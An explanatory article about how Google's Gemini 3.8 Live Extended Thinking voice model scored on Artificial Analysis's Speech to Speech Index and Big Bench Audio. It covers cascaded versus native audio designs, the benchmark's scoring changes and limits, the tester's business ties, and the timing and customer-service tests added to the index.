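# Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking on the Speech to Speech Index and Big Bench Audio

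## What the two scores are and how voice models are tested

Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking is a Google voice model that people speak to and that replies in speech. Google released it on 15 September 2026 and announced two scores measured by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. The model scored 82.6 on the Speech to Speech Index, the highest score on that ranking at the time, and 97.7% on Big Bench Audio, a test of spoken reasoning. By December 2026, other models had passed both scores.

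Big Bench Audio is a test of 1,000 recorded questions. The model answered 97.7% of them correctly and got about 23 wrong. Its 82.6 on the Speech to Speech Index is a composite score on a scale from 0 to 100. Big Bench Audio makes up a quarter of the index, so the 82.6 already includes the 97.7% result. Three measures of live or simulated calls make up the rest.

*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presented both models. Google recommends Extended Thinking for difficult, many-step tasks and Gemini 3.8 Live for high-volume services that have to keep costs low (Google DeepMind, *Live dialogue*). Both are meant for developers who build voice agents, software that holds a spoken conversation and completes tasks for the caller during it.

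### Two designs for a voice agent

In one of the scenarios for human testers in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, someone calls a dental clinic and asks for a new-patient check-up on Tuesday at 9:30, or on the earliest free morning if that slot is taken.

In a cascaded system, three programs handle the call in turn. A speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text. A text language model, the kind behind an ordinary chatbot, uses that text and the clinic's instructions to work out what to do. To look at the calendar, it issues a tool call, which is a structured message that names a function in the clinic's software and fills in the details it needs, such as the date and the type of appointment. The software runs the function and returns a result, for example that Tuesday is full and Wednesday at 8:45 is free. The language model writes a sentence offering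 Wednesday, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. If the caller agrees, the process repeats, this time with a tool call that books the appointment.

A speech-to-speech model, or native audio model, takes in the caller's voice as audio and produces its reply as audio. It issues the same tool calls to the same calendar, but the part of the system that reasons doesn't need a transcript of what the caller said.

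A transcript omits tone of voice. "Wednesday's fine" reads the same whether the caller is pleased or giving up, and a text model that receives only the words cannot tell the difference. A native model receives the audio, so it at least has the tone to work from. Google says in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that this earlier model recognises pitch and pace better than its predecessor, and Google DeepMind advertises a related translation model as preserving the speaker's intonation in the other language. These are the seller's descriptions of its own products, though it is clear how a model that receives audio could do these things.

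Transcripts also contain mistakes. Engineers measure these by the word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* gives rates from Artificial Analysis of 4.0% when the recogniser works while the person is still talking and 2.6% when it does not have to, so this step alone trades accuracy for speed. At 4.0%, a 25-word request contains one error on average. Often the error is harmless, but if it falls on "Tuesday", the language model cannot check the recording and will give a fluent answer about the wrong day. Native models mishear too, and they may produce no intermediate text in which an engineer can find the mistake. A cascade does produce that text, and it also lets engineers replace one component and keep the other two.

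A native model should respond faster than a cascade. A cascade's delays add up because the recogniser has to settle on a wording, the language model has to start its answer, and the synthesiser needs enough of a sentence to begin speaking. Developers can shorten the wait by overlapping these stages, but the hand-offs remain. A native model has no hand-offs but can still be slow for other reasons, which the next part of this section explains.

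The cascade has been better at reasoning because its middle step can use the strongest text model available, whereas a native model has to both reason well and handle sound. Artificial Analysis says it created Big Bench Audio to find out whether the simpler native design performs worse as a result.

A native audio system can use more than one model. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, a rival of the Gemini models, uses a voice model to hold the conversation and can hand reasoning and tool calls to a separate backend model, either Astra or Sol. Artificial Analysis ranks it among native audio models because the firm's definition of native audio depends on whether a system takes in and produces audio, not on how many models it uses. Only native audio models can appear in the index. Cascaded platforms take part in Artificial Analysis's live comparisons with human callers but get no index score, so the 82.6,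 though the highest on the index, doesn't show that a model is better than every voice agent on the market.

### Why reasoning costs time

Language models that reason produce intermediate steps before they answer. They generate these steps one token (a small unit of text or sound) at a time, and the answer depends on the result, so more steps make the answer later. A three-second wait is usually fine in a typed chat, but on the telephone it is long enough for a caller to ask whether anyone is there.

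Google lets developers choose where to stand on this trade-off through a setting called the thinking level, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies. Measurements of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the predecessor of the September models, give an idea of the stakes. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*, Artificial Analysis recorded the following:

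| Thinking level | Big Bench Audio | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| High | 95.9% | 2.98 seconds |
| Minimal | 70.5% | 0.96 seconds |

On Big Bench Audio, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took two seconds longer at the High thinking level than at Minimal and scored 25 percentage points higher, with 41 wrong answers in a thousand instead of 295. The testing company Scale AI also found that High did better on a different audio test, scoring 36.1% against 26.8% at Minimal, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live model evaluation*. With gaps this large, a score for the model means little unless the thinking level is given, and Artificial Analysis lists each level as a separate entry.

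Time to first audio, the usual measure of a voice model's delay, is the number of seconds between the end of a question and the first sound of the reply. Artificial Analysis averages it over the Big Bench Audio questions. Those are reasoning puzzles, so the average probably overstates the delay for easy questions, such as what hours a swimming pool is open on Sunday.

Time to first audio has a second limitation that matters for Extended Thinking, because Google designed the model to speak while it is still working. It narrates its progress, and tool calls run in the background while the conversation continues. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the launch as an attempt to address the latency problem of voice agents, and mentions that the model uses short early phrases such as "let me check that". Such a phrase fills the silence,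 but the caller still has to wait for the answer. If time to first audio ends at the first sound, it would end at the holding phrase. A short time to first audio is therefore weaker evidence of a quick answer for a model like this than for one that stays silent until it has an answer.

### Who does the measuring

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started Artificial Analysis in 2023 as a side project. Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and could find almost no independent comparisons of models' accuracy, speed and cost. The website opened to the public in January 2024, and two years later the company had just over 20 people, the founders said in the Latent Space podcast episode *Artificial Analysis* (2026).

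Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself because, according to Hill-Smith, AI companies each prompt their own models in whatever way makes them look best. His example is Google, which prepared 32 worked examples for every topic of a well-known exam so that its Gemini 1.0 Ultra would score higher than OpenAI's GPT-4. An outside tester prevents this by asking every model the same questions in the same way. So it matters that Artificial Analysis measured the 82.6 and the 97.7%, even though most people first saw them in Google's announcement. Wheatley introduced the launch results with the words "if Google is to be believed". That caution is fair about which results Google chose to print, but it applies less to these two scores.

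Artificial Analysis earns money from two groups of customers. Businesses that use AI pay for data, reports and advice; the company's *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a subscription for small organisations at $417 a month per seat and custom prices for large ones. Companies that build AI pay for private benchmarking of their own products, and Artificial Analysis also invites model developers to get in touch about "launch support". Some of the firms it ranks may therefore be its clients. Its stated policy is that providers cannot pay for results, changes in methodology or a place on the website. The company displays the names of many well-known organisations that have cited its work in public, including Google, but being on that list does not mean an organisation is a client.

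An AI company could cheat less visibly by giving the tester a better model than the public gets. AI companies sometimes let Artificial Analysis test a model through a private connection before release, and Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the model behind such a connection could differ from the public version. To check for this, Artificial Analysis registers accounts that don't carry its name and repeats the tests through them, which it calls a mystery shopper policy. He said no AI company has objected, since each wants to be sure that its competitors can't manipulate the results either. The check is sensible and the companies' reason for accepting it is believable, but this account comes from the founders themselves, in an interview with Shawn Wang, whom Artificial Analysis names among its backers.

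Artificial Analysis's relationship with Google goes beyond testing its products. It had early access to Gemini 3 Pro, as The Decoder reported in *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race*. In October 2026 it placed Gemini 4 Carbon first in its main ranking of language models while Google was still limiting the model to selected users, as it disclosed in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). On 10 November the two companies launched a benchmark that Google DeepMind had built and that appeared exclusively on Artificial Analysis's site. According to Artificial Analysis's *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), it has 200 private tasks in which an AI agent uses visually complicated files, such as engineering schematics or clinical scans, to produce a report, spreadsheet or similar document. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 57%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon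 with 54%.

Google lost on a test it made itself, which does not suggest favouritism. The result is weak evidence about the voice scores, though, because the benchmark doesn't test speech and came out two months after them. Artificial Analysis also has ties to other companies. In September 2026 it formed an alliance for testing cyber defence with IBM, NVIDIA, Vercel and Collinear AI (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Vercel's founder, Guillermo Rauch, is another of Artificial Analysis's backers. According to the transcript of Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, Cameron said in June that NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google had each cited the company's work at a product launch within about three weeks. A tester in this position depends on the cooperation of labs that also need its results.

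When Latent Space asked about possible abuses, the biggest problem Hill-Smith raised was that AI companies work towards a test once everybody watches it, so scores can rise faster than the general ability the test is meant to measure. He was not accusing anyone of training on the answers. The only remedy he saw was to keep building new tests. The speech index has changed its components twice since it began in June 2026.

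### The word "quality"

Google's announcement and Wheatley called the ranking the "Speech to Speech Quality Index", while Artificial Analysis calls it the "Speech to Speech Index". Both names refer to the same index and the same score of 82.6.

Google probably took the extra word, "quality", from Artificial Analysis, whose *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* uses it for how well a model does on tests, as opposed to its price or speed. Applied to speech, the word suggests a clear and pleasant voice, which no part of the index scores. On Big Bench Audio, a judge model checks whether the answer is correct. The success rate for live calls depends on whether the system made the right tool calls. Another quarter of the index comes from τ-Voice, a simulated customer-service test. In its first version, the artificial caller read the tested model's own transcript instead of listening to its voice,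 so a model that sounded tinny and robotic could have earned full marks.

The sound of a model's voice can affect only the remaining quarter of the index, which is based on votes by people who talk to two unidentified models and choose the one they prefer. Some of them will surely have chosen the nicer voice. But their votes also reflect everything else about the call, so nobody can tell from Gemini's 82.6 how much of it, if any, is due to how the model sounds.

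## December 2024 to May 2026: Big Bench Audio and the rise of reasoning scores

In October 2024, OpenAI opened a public trial of its Realtime API, which lets developers use its native audio models. On 20 December 2024, Artificial Analysis released Big Bench Audio to measure how much reasoning ability such models lose. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes the test and the first results.

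The questions come from Big Bench Hard, a text benchmark published in 2022. Artificial Analysis took 250 questions from each of four categories, avoiding tasks that depend on visuals or whose wording could become ambiguous when read aloud. It then converted the questions to speech using 23 synthetic voices from text-to-speech models that ranked near the top of another of its comparisons.

Synthetic voices sometimes misread or skip a word. To catch these errors, the company compared transcriptions of the recordings with the original text and computed the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Staff checked the unclear cases by hand.

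### The questions, and what guessing would score

A Formal Fallacies question presents an argument in everyday words, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion follows. In the example Artificial Analysis publishes, the first premise is that all of Glenna's close friends are also close friends of Tamara, and the second is that anyone who is neither Deborah's half-sister nor Nila's workmate is a close friend of Glenna. The argument concludes that anyone who is neither Deborah's half-sister nor Nila's workmate is a close friend of Tamara. It is valid because any such person is a close friend of Glenna by the second premise, and therefore of Tamara by the first.

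Navigate questions describe a walk, and the model must decide whether it ends at the starting point. For example, someone takes ten steps, turns round, takes four steps and then six more, and turns round again. The answer is yes, because the walker takes ten steps out and 4 + 6 = 10 steps back. The final turn only changes which way the walker faces.

Object Counting questions are addition problems. In the published example, the speaker owns three blackberries, two strawberries, three oranges and one each of six other fruits, for a total of 3 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 14 fruits.

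In Web of Lies, people say whether others lie or tell the truth. In one question, Leda tells the truth. Alexis says that Leda lies, so Alexis is lying. Sal says that Alexis lies, so Sal is truthful. Phoebe vouches for Sal and Gwenn vouches for Phoebe, so both are truthful, and the answer to the question about Gwenn is yes.

Three of the four categories have only two possible answers, so random guessing would get about 375 of those 750 questions right. Guesses at the counting questions would seldom succeed. If one in fifteen did, they would add about 17 correct answers. Guessing would therefore score about 37.5% or slightly more, and the useful part of the scale runs from there to 100%.

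This changes how the middling scores look. Suppose that a model really solves a share *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest. Its score *s* is then roughly

*s* = *k* + 0.375 × (1 − *k*), which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.375) / 0.625.

A score of 66% corresponds to solving about 46% of the questions, and a score of 92% to solving about 87%. This estimate is crude because it treats faulty reasoning as random guessing, but it is more accurate than assuming that a model scoring 66% solved two-thirds of the questions.

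Some models score below the guessing level. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed Moshi at 4.4%, FLM-Audio at 16.0% and Freeze-Omni at 33.4% in late November 2026. Bad logic alone is unlikely to produce 4.4% on a test of mostly yes-or-no questions, so these models probably often failed to give a usable answer.

### How a spoken answer gets its mark

Marking starts with a transcript of the model's spoken answer, which OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper produced in the 2024 version of the test. A judge model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then received the transcript, the official answer and the original question, and replied with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Artificial Analysis instructed the judge to accept numbers written as words and to overlook misspelt names such as "Lida" for "Leda", since the sound of a fictional person's name doesn't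 determine its spelling.

Two of the judge's other instructions can conflict. The judge was to mark the first answer proposed if a reply contradicted itself, but only the final answer if the reply showed working before it. A model might count the fruit aloud, arrive at thirteen, notice that it left out the plum and finish with fourteen. That reply is wrong under the first instruction and right under the second. Such replies may have been rare in 2024, but a model that reasons out loud will produce more of them, and in May 2026 the company revised its marking to deal with them.

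### The gap between text and speech in 2024

Artificial Analysis ran the questions in four configurations, so that it could see where a model lost marks:

| Configuration | Question | Answer | Result for GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | written | written | 92% |
| Text to speech | written | spoken | 74% |
| Speech to text | spoken | written | shown in a chart |
| Speech to speech | spoken | spoken | 66% |

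The company ran each experiment three times and averaged the results. GPT-4o scored 18 percentage points lower when it answered in speech, and another 8 points lower when the question was also spoken. Artificial Analysis concluded that both speech input and speech output contributed to the gap.

The 26-point difference may not be due to audio alone, though, because the scores come from two different models. The text version of GPT-4o from August 2024 scored 92%, and GPT-4o Realtime Preview from October scored 66%. OpenAI may have weakened the model's reasoning while adapting it for live conversation, and the table doesn't separate that effect from the difficulty of hearing and speaking. The distinction hardly mattered to developers choosing between the products on sale.

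The company also built a cascade from Whisper, the text version of GPT-4o and OpenAI's TTS-1 speech synthesiser. The cascade lost very little accuracy compared with plain text. Artificial Analysis therefore recommended cascades for applications where accurate reasoning is critical, but added that the gap might narrow.

Google had no speech-to-speech result in this first round. The Gemini 1.5 models, Flash and Pro in versions from May and September 2024, accepted audio but replied in text, so Artificial Analysis tested them that way. In one published example, Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly explains why a spoken argument about a woman named Myra is valid. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly counts 18 pieces of fruit in a list. Artificial Analysis showed the Gemini scores in a chart but based its written conclusions on GPT-4o. It promised to test the next model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on speech to speech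 soon.

### From 66% to 97%

The best speech-to-speech scores rose by about 31 points over the following seventeen months. The dates below are when each score's source was published.

| Date | Model | Big Bench Audio |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | GPT-4o Realtime Preview | 66% |
| August 2025 | GPT Realtime | 82.8% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog | 92% |
| November 2025 | Step-Audio-R1 Realtime | 96.1% |
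| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 95.9% |
| March 2026 | Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime | 97.0% |
| May 2026 | GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 96.6% |
| May 2026 | Grok Voice 1.0 | 97.1% |

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) reports that its new model, GPT Realtime, scored 82.8% on Big Bench Audio, up from 65.6% for the December 2024 model. The error rate halved, from 34.4% to 17.2%. The announcement doesn't say who ran the test, but Artificial Analysis later listed the same model at 83.3%, which supports OpenAI's figure.

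The next two rows come from the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), in which the Chinese company StepFun presented an audio model trained to reason at length before it answers. The report gives a score of 96.1% and a delay of 0.92 seconds for a live version of the model, and 92% and 0.63 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog. Google offered the Gemini model with and without thinking, and Artificial Analysis lists the two settings separately, with 90.7% and 3.87 seconds with thinking, and 68.6% and 0.63 seconds without. StepFun seems to have combined the score of one setting with the delay of the other, presumably by accident, since the error favored a competitor.

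By then a high rank on Big Bench Audio had become a selling point. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promoted its Grok Voice Agent as first on the test, with a time to first audio of less than a second. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, announced on 26 March (Wu and Ding, 2026), ranked second, behind Step-Audio R1.1, a later version of StepFun's model.

OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 on 7 May. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), the model at its High level scored "15.2% higher" than GPT-Realtime-1.5. The score rose from 81.4% to 96.6%, so the 15.2 refers to percentage points, and the relative increase was nearly 19%. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported that GPT-Realtime-2 was tied for third place with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, behind Step-Audio R1.1 and the xAI model now listed as Grok Voice 1.0.

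### The price of a high score in seconds

Most of this rise came from models that reason before they answer. Three of them have published scores both with little or no reasoning and with a lot of it, and the pattern is much the same in each:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning | Gain | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog | 68.6% at 0.63 s | 90.7% at 3.87 s | 22.1 points | 3.24 s |
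| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 70.5% at 0.96 s | 95.9% at 2.98 s | 25.4 points | 2.02 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 71.8% at 1.12 s | 96.6% at 2.33 s | 24.8 points | 1.21 s |

At the Minimal thinking level, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored only two points higher than Gemini 2.5 and was a third of a second slower. At the High level, it gained five points and was almost a second faster. If the 70.5% score at Minimal includes lucky guesses at the rate estimated above, the model solved only about 53% of the puzzles at that level and about 93% at High.

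A developer using Gemini 3.1 Flash Live for telephone calls could not get the score at High with the delay at Minimal. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* puts the delay that suits live conversation at less than half a second. Minimal took about twice that and High six times. The extra two seconds at High don't help a caller who wants to know when the clinic opens, but they might help a lot when a request combines several conditions, such as the earliest free morning that week with a particular dentist.

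The same problem affects GPT-Realtime-2. Its 96.6% score is for the High setting, but OpenAI sets the model to Low by default, so developers who keep the default are not using the configuration that was tested.

The trade-off between accuracy and speed is much weaker across different models. In May 2026, Step-Audio R1.1 scored 97.6% at 1.51 seconds and Grok Voice 1.0 scored 97.1% at 1.25 seconds, so both were more accurate and faster than GPT-Realtime-2 at High. A model can save time by starting to reason before the question ends. The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* says that StepFun modeled its live version on two earlier systems, one that thinks while it listens and one that thinks while it speaks. Some of the reasoning then happens while the caller or the model is talking, so the caller doesn't experience it as silence.

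Delays can also change after a launch. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-Realtime-2 at High as still scoring 96.6%, but with a delay of 1.14 seconds, about half its delay in May and nearly the same as at Minimal. OpenAI may have sped up the service, or the model may have begun to open its replies with a holding phrase. The delay for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at High was still 2.99 seconds.

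### Two changes to the scoring

In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis twice changed how it computes the score. The version history in its methodology lists changes only to the scoring, not to the 1,000 questions.

Until March 2026 the score was the share of correct answers among the questions that a model had answered. Questions on which it returned an error or nothing at all dropped out of the calculation. Since then the company has divided the number of correct answers by 1,000, whatever happened to the rest. Take a model that answers 900 questions and gets 880 of them right:

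- Old rule: 880 / 900 = 97.8%
- New rule: 880 / 1,000 = 88.0%

Under the old rule, this model would have ranked above one that answered all 1,000 questions and got 970 right, which is absurd for a ranking used to choose a model for customers. It would also have scored highest if the questions it failed to answer were the hardest ones. A caller who asks a question and hears silence has no answer, and the new rule counts that properly, even if a dropped connection isn't evidence about reasoning.

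The company also changed the judge from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the new rule's effect on real models. StepFun quoted a score of 92% for Gemini 2.5 with thinking in November 2025, while Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), published in March, reported 90.7%. Fourteen unanswered questions would explain the drop, but so would rounding combined with a stricter judge.

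The May change concerned long-winded answers. The company updated the judge model and the software around it so that they would more reliably recognise a correct final answer when the model had talked through wrong alternatives first, as in the case of the forgotten plum. Scores from before and after the change are available for several models. The earlier figures come from The Decoder and Google, and the later ones from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard:

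| Model | Before May 2026 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime | 97.0% | 97.6% | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 95.9% | 96.6% | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | 70.5% | 71.3% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog, with thinking | 90.7% | 90.7% | 0 |

The increases are six, seven and eight questions in a thousand. A fairer judge would produce this pattern, although new runs of the models might have contributed. Gemini 2.5 may have gained nothing because its answers were shorter, or because the company never regraded its old replies.

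The leading models were no more than six questions apart, so the change in marking could alter their order. Step-Audio R1.1's old score of 97.0% is below the 97.1% that Grok Voice 1.0 received in May, but under the same marking Step-Audio led by half a point. The model Google launched in September scored 97.7%, which is 1.8 points above the 95.9% reported at Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's launch. The better estimate of the progress is 1.1 points, the gap when Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is also scored under the newer marking.

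### Could the models have learned the answers?

Anyone can download Big Bench Audio, and every record in it contains the official answer next to the name of the sound file. The text of the questions has been online even longer. AI companies train their models on large amounts of material from the web, so a model's training data may include the questions, and perhaps the answers.

The best evidence against plain memorisation is the effect of the thinking level. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live answered 254 more questions correctly at High than at Minimal, and GPT-Realtime-2 answered 248 more. A model that had memorised the answers would not need another second or two of thinking to get them right.

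That reply doesn't cover practice on similar puzzles. Web of Lies puzzles all have the same shape, and a programmer could produce a million of them in an afternoon by changing the names and accusations. A model trained on these would still be reasoning during the test, but its score would exaggerate how well it reasons about anything else. This could happen without any AI company cheating, because logic puzzles are ordinary training material. *A Benchmark for Audio Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Christop, Czyżnikiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 55 templates so that other researchers can fill them with unpublished recordings and rerun it. Doing the same for Big Bench Audio would expose memorised answers, but not practice on the same kinds of puzzle.

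### Clean voices and questions made for reading

The recordings are easier to understand than most telephone calls. The voices come from some of the best synthesisers available, and the company checked the recordings against the written text, which tends to remove anything that a recogniser finds hard to follow. The recordings have no coughs, mid-sentence changes of mind or background noise. Synthetic speech can be more varied. *SpeechR* (2025), another test of spoken reasoning, uses 37 synthetic American English voices with 15 emotional tones.

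Clean audio makes reasoning easier to measure. If a model gets the fruit question wrong in a noisy recording, nobody can tell whether it miscounted or misheard. When the voice is clear, a miscount is more likely. Every model is also tested on the same 1,000 files. However, a score of 97% doesn't measure how well a model would handle a caller with a heavy accent on a bad line.

A more serious criticism is that the test only requires a model to hear words. Somebody could type the questions into a chatbot without losing any information needed to answer them, which is why the 2024 cascade did so well. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes a more recent example, Audex, which scored 90 on Big Bench Audio. Audex transcribes the question, reasons about the text and produces speech in a separate step, so it works like a cascade even though a single model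 does all the steps.

Christop and colleagues excluded such questions on purpose. Their first rule was that a language model must not be able to solve a task from only the output of one specialised program, such as a transcript. A typical question asks whether a recording contains as many bell rings as cat meows. Another asks whether "green" answers a man's question, so the model must work out which speaker is male. All four categories of Big Bench Audio would fail this rule.

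On those tasks, even the best system scored only slightly above chance. Half the correct answers are yes and half are no, so guessing gives 50%, and the top score was 56.2%, from a cascade of Whisper and a text model. No native audio model scored above 54.7%, though Christop and colleagues say people find the questions easy. They tested open models such as Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, none among the leaders on Big Bench Audio, so their results can't be used to predict how Gemini or Grok would have done. The results do show that a listening test can be hard for models even when it requires no difficult logic.

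StepFun's results point the same way. Its researchers found that audio models asked to reason tended to do so from an imagined transcript. A model would call a song melancholy because the lyrics mentioned sadness, and ignore the minor key. The researchers trained Step-Audio-R1 to refer to the sound itself. It scored 98.7% on Big Bench Audio with written answers, up from 59.1% for the company's previous model. It also improved on three of the other four tests in the comparison, so the training helped with more than puzzles. But its score on MMAU, which includes music and environmental sounds, slipped from 78.0% to 77.7%, which suggests that a model can improve greatly on Big Bench Audio without getting better at understanding music and noises.

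In the same comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the average of the five tests, 85.1% to 81.5%, but lost to it on Big Bench Audio, 92.1% to 96.1%. A ranking based only on spoken logic puzzles would therefore have put the weaker overall model first.

Artificial Analysis built Big Bench Audio to compare speech with text, so every question has to work equally well in writing. This rules out questions about cat noises, for example, which have no written version. Few other tests offered such a comparison. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), which also examines the gap between voice and text, surveys earlier benchmarks and marks AudioBench, VoiceBench and URO-Bench as testing neither general reasoning nor that gap.

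Speech-to-speech models now score above the 92% that GPT-4o achieved on text versions of this sort of puzzle in 2024. It is less clear whether the gap between speech and text has closed, because text models have also improved and a fair comparison would use one from 2026.

### Little room at the top

In May 2026, first-place Step-Audio R1.1 led the two models tied for third by ten questions in a thousand. The following month, Artificial Analysis (2026) called the scores "tightly clustered at the top". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a general problem, with tests meant to stay hard for years now exhausted by AI models within months. Scores on Big Bench Audio rose from 66% to 96.1% in eleven months.

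The test still separates models below the top. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 71.8% at Minimal reasoning, 93.3% at Medium and 96.6% at High, so moving from Medium to High roughly halves the number of wrong answers. Smaller and cheaper models still score far below 100%, and GPT Realtime Mini scored 63.6%. Even among the leaders, a one-point difference is more significant than it looks if it isn't just luck, because 34 wrong answers are over 40% more than 24.

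The four best models of May 2026 could solve nearly every puzzle in Big Bench Audio, so its scores would have given a buyer little help in choosing between them. When Artificial Analysis compared the leading models in June, it found that the important differences were in how they handled the timing of a conversation and whether they could complete a customer's request.

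## June 2026: the first combined index adds conversation timing and simulated service calls

In Big Bench Audio, a model hears a complete question and then answers it. People on the telephone hesitate, change their minds and talk over the other person, and they usually want something done by the end of the call. A model can do very well on Big Bench Audio and still handle such calls poorly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its High thinking level answers 96.6% of the benchmark's questions correctly, but Artificial Analysis found that it mishandles about a quarter of the situations in a test of conversational timing. NVIDIA's PersonaPlex handles 91.0% of those situations correctly but scores 19.1% on Big Bench Audio, well below the guessing level.

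In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 VoiceChat* (2026) described intelligence and conversational dynamics as two distinct dimensions of a voice model. On 23 June the company combined them with a third test in version 1.0 of the Speech to Speech Index:

index = (Big Bench Audio + Full Duplex Bench + τ-Voice) / 3

Full Duplex Bench covers conversation timing, and τ-Voice covers customer-service tasks. To appear in the index, a model needed a valid result on both of these tests and Big Bench Audio. This excluded StepFun's Step-Audio R1.1, which had the best Big Bench Audio score of the spring but no published result on the other two.

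### Four tests of timing

A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time. Artificial Analysis took two of its four timing tests from *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) and the other two from a later version of the benchmark.

The first is pause handling. A caller to the dental clinic might say "I'd like to come in on", look at a calendar for most of a second, and then say "Tuesday". A model passes if it stays quiet during the gap or only murmurs "mm-hmm", and fails if it asks during the gap which day the caller wants. The original test has 216 pauses lasting 0.4 to 1 second from recordings of real conversations, and 137 synthetic samples. Any speech counts as taking over unless it lasts less than a second and contains fewer than two words.

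In the turn-taking test, the model should answer once the caller has finished speaking. If the caller says "Tuesday at 9:30, please", the model passes by replying and fails by saying nothing. The original test has 119 recordings, each followed by five seconds of silence. Lin, Lian and colleagues measured the delay separately, so a reply that started after four seconds still counted as taking the turn.

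The other two tests, from *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), measure how the model reacts when the caller makes a sound while it is talking. If the model is listing Wednesday's free appointments and the caller cuts in to ask about Thursday, it should deal with Thursday. It fails if it ignores the question and finishes the list. If the caller only says "mm-hmm", which linguists call a backchannel, the model should continue with the list, and it fails if it treats the sound as a new request. The tests use 200 synthetic interruptions and 99 synthetic backchannels, and GPT-4o judges each reaction from a transcript of what the model said afterwards.

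A model that always behaves the same way loses points on one test in each pair. Moshi spoke during 98% of the pauses in real conversations and after 94% of the finished turns, so it did well at turn-taking mainly because it hardly ever stayed quiet. The second pair showed a similar trade-off in two commercial models. GPT-4o Realtime responded to 78% of interruptions and resumed its answer after 70% of backchannels, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash Live responded to 33% of interruptions and resumed after 93% of backchannels.

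Artificial Analysis left out two tests from version 1.5, one in which the caller speaks to someone else in the room and one in which a stranger talks in the background. GPT-4o Realtime wrongly replied to 91% of the remarks meant for another person and 93% of the background speech. Both kinds of speech are common in calls from an office or a train, and a high score on the four chosen tests doesn't show that a model can handle them.

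*A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes the first version of the test as single-turn, mostly English and static. Lin, Lian and colleagues say they had not yet linked their measures to what people prefer, so it is unclear how much a caller would notice the difference between a score of 95% and one of 85%.

### A customer, a jigsaw and four database changes

Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* points out that timing tests such as Full-Duplex-Bench are separate from any test of tool use, so they can't show how the two are related. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, measured both in the same simulated call. Most of them work at Sierra, which had earlier built a text version of the benchmark. There are 278 tasks in three domains:

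- Airline, 50 tasks, such as changing or cancelling a flight
- Retail, 114 tasks, such as returning a product or altering an order
- Telecom, 114 tasks, such as resolving a billing problem or changing a plan

One of the retail calls, which Ray and colleagues print in full, shows how the test works.

Before the call, the agent receives a policy document and a set of tools. The policy requires it to identify the caller by email address, or by name and postcode, and to describe any change and get a clear yes before making it. The agent can change an order's address or contents only while the order is pending, and once it has changed the contents, it can't alter the order again. Some tools look up customers, orders and products, and others update the shop's database.

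The language model GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines. Its instructions describe Mei Patel, a polite woman of few words with a poor memory. She has ordered a 1,000-piece jigsaw that may be too hard for her child and wants to swap it for the easiest one with the fewest pieces. She also thinks she may have mistyped her address. She knows her name and address but can't remember her email. An ElevenLabs speech synthesiser reads her lines in the voice of a woman in her late twenties with a thick Sichuan accent. Software adds the sound of a busy street, car horns, telephone compression and short dropouts.

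The caller and the agent exchange audio in 200-millisecond steps, so they can talk at the same time. The simulation doesn't have to run in real time, so a large, slow language model can play the caller without causing awkward silences. While the agent talks, a language model checks every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt or say "mm-hmm".

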